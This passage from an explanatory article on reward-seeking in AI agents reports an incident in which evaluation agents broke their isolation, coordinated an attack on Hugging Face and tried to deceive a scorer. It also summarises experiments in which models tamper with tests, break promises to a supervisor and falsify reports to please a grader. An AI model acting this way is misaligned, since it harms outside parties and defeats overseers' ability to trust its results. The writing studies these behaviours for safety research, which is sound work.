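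A more serious incident followed in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher investigated it at the company for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators judged that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by a search for the answers.

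Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the results the evaluation required. They then spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, because they believed it would also check how they had obtained those results. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not implemented any such check, and the results the agents already had would have passed.

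In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others joined to get solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

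A desire to pass explains this better than a desire to do the tasks, since an agent that cared about the task could have reported that it was impossible. But it doesn't fully explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An agent that wanted only its own score would avoid that risk if it had anything to lose. Some of these agents thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have had nothing to lose. Or they may have cared about the whole group's success, or training may have made them cooperative.

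The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out its real reasons. Greenblatt adds that an unusually persistent internal model accounted for most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%, so the incident may reveal little about other models. Anthropic faces the problem too, and says in an assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents that reducing reward hacking during reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance.

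### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that during capabilities-focused training, models came to reason more about how their environments grade, reward or oversee them. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. But a model can reason about a grader without having its approval as a goal.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this difference by changing what models believe. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work.

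Researchers trained copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one version, the documents claimed that the grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite. The other version swapped the two preferences. None of the documents showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the model couldn't simply copy such behavior from them.

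The experiment only works if the authorities' preferences conflict. In an earlier attempt, Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs about one authority at a time, and the models tended to assume that the others agreed. A model that wrote in the grader's favourite style might have thought that users liked it too. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because models can recognise this as a test. In one case, a model chose the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that choice.

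To test their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of the four sets of coding tasks.

They then studied four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 model, which had no safety training. They began with harmless choices in computer code, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training. When the conflict in the documents was instead between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less.

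Another experiment used a choice that matters more. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then decide whether to break the promise to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents claimed | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards completing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
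| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task completed | 24% | 9% |

Both checkpoints broke their promise more often in the first case, whereas a model that followed its developer's wishes would have done so more often in the second. The swap in beliefs roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. A separate test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

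Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, both of which had learned to cheat by tampering with the tests. On one choice of coding style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, and the original by 33. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points. The documents never mentioned these cheats, so the models seem to have learned a more general tendency to follow the grader's preferences.

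This is stronger evidence about motives than a record of cheating, because the researchers changed a belief and the behaviour changed with it. But their definition deliberately covers both models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The documents may also have had side effects. At the early checkpoint, both versions of the documents made the model break its promise less often than it had before reading them, perhaps because both made honesty more prominent.

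Højmark and colleagues also cite a finding from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, a report on the model's behaviour and risks. When researchers pushed the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. The Craftax study had looked for a representation with this kind of influence but found none. But a representation of the grader can have this influence even if the model uses it only to work out what its task is.

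### Offering a counterfeit that the agent can recognise

A more direct test would offer an agent something like the burglar's replica, a counterfeit that the agent knows will raise the reading without achieving the goal. One transcript from Højmark and colleagues comes close. A user asks for an odd number, but data attached to the request shows that a grader rewards even ones, and a late o3 checkpoint knowingly ignores the user to satisfy the grader. However, they picked this transcript as a striking example, and the model might have taken the grader's rule as its real instruction.

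The July incident also resembled this test, because the agents tried to pass without completing their tasks. But nobody controlled what the agents believed, and those given impossible tasks had no honest way to succeed. Among other precautions, a proper experiment needs an honest option that can work.

Researchers should first check that the agent correctly predicts what the counterfeit will do, so that they don't mistake a prediction error for a bad goal. They should also keep similar offers out of the agent's training. Otherwise, an agent that accepts may only be repeating what earned reward before, as Africa and Ting's models may have done when they gave themselves high grades.

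Different counterfeits would test different parts of the chain between the diamond and the guard's decision. In each offer below, the guard knows it will lose the diamond.

| What the guard gets in return | What it may value if it accepts |
|---|---|
| A reward register set to 1 | Reward |
| A photograph over the camera lens | The picture, or the reward that follows from it |
| A change to its memory that will make it believe the diamond is safe | Its own future confidence |
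| A glass replica on the shelf | Anything that looks like a diamond, or the owner's satisfaction |

Disconnecting the reward before offering the photograph would help show whether the guard wants the picture itself. The researchers should also test whether the guard protects the diamond when doing so lowers its reading, since a guard that turns down every counterfeit might just dislike unfamiliar offers. If it passes this test too, the case that it values the diamond is much stronger.

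Some guards will care about both the diamond and the reward, and the researchers can measure the balance by changing the size of the reward. Suppose a safe diamond is worth d to the guard, and each unit of reward is worth w. Guarding has a 0.8 chance of keeping the diamond and earning a reward of R, while the counterfeit earns R for certain and loses the diamond. The guard should accept if

wR > 0.8(d + wR),

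which is the same as R > 4d/w. If it starts accepting when R reaches 8, a safe diamond is worth about as much to it as two units of reward. A yes-or-no test with a single small reward would have missed its interest in reward entirely.

The hardest part is making sure that the guard isn't refusing because it fears being caught. Researchers could use Højmark and colleagues' method and train two copies of the guard on different documents. One copy would learn that the owner always discovers such swaps and punishes them, and the other would learn that nobody ever finds out. A guard that wants the diamond should refuse in both cases, while one that only fears punishment should refuse only if it expects to be caught. The comparison works only if the guard believes the documents, and Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether more capable models will, because those models may realise that someone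 has changed their beliefs.
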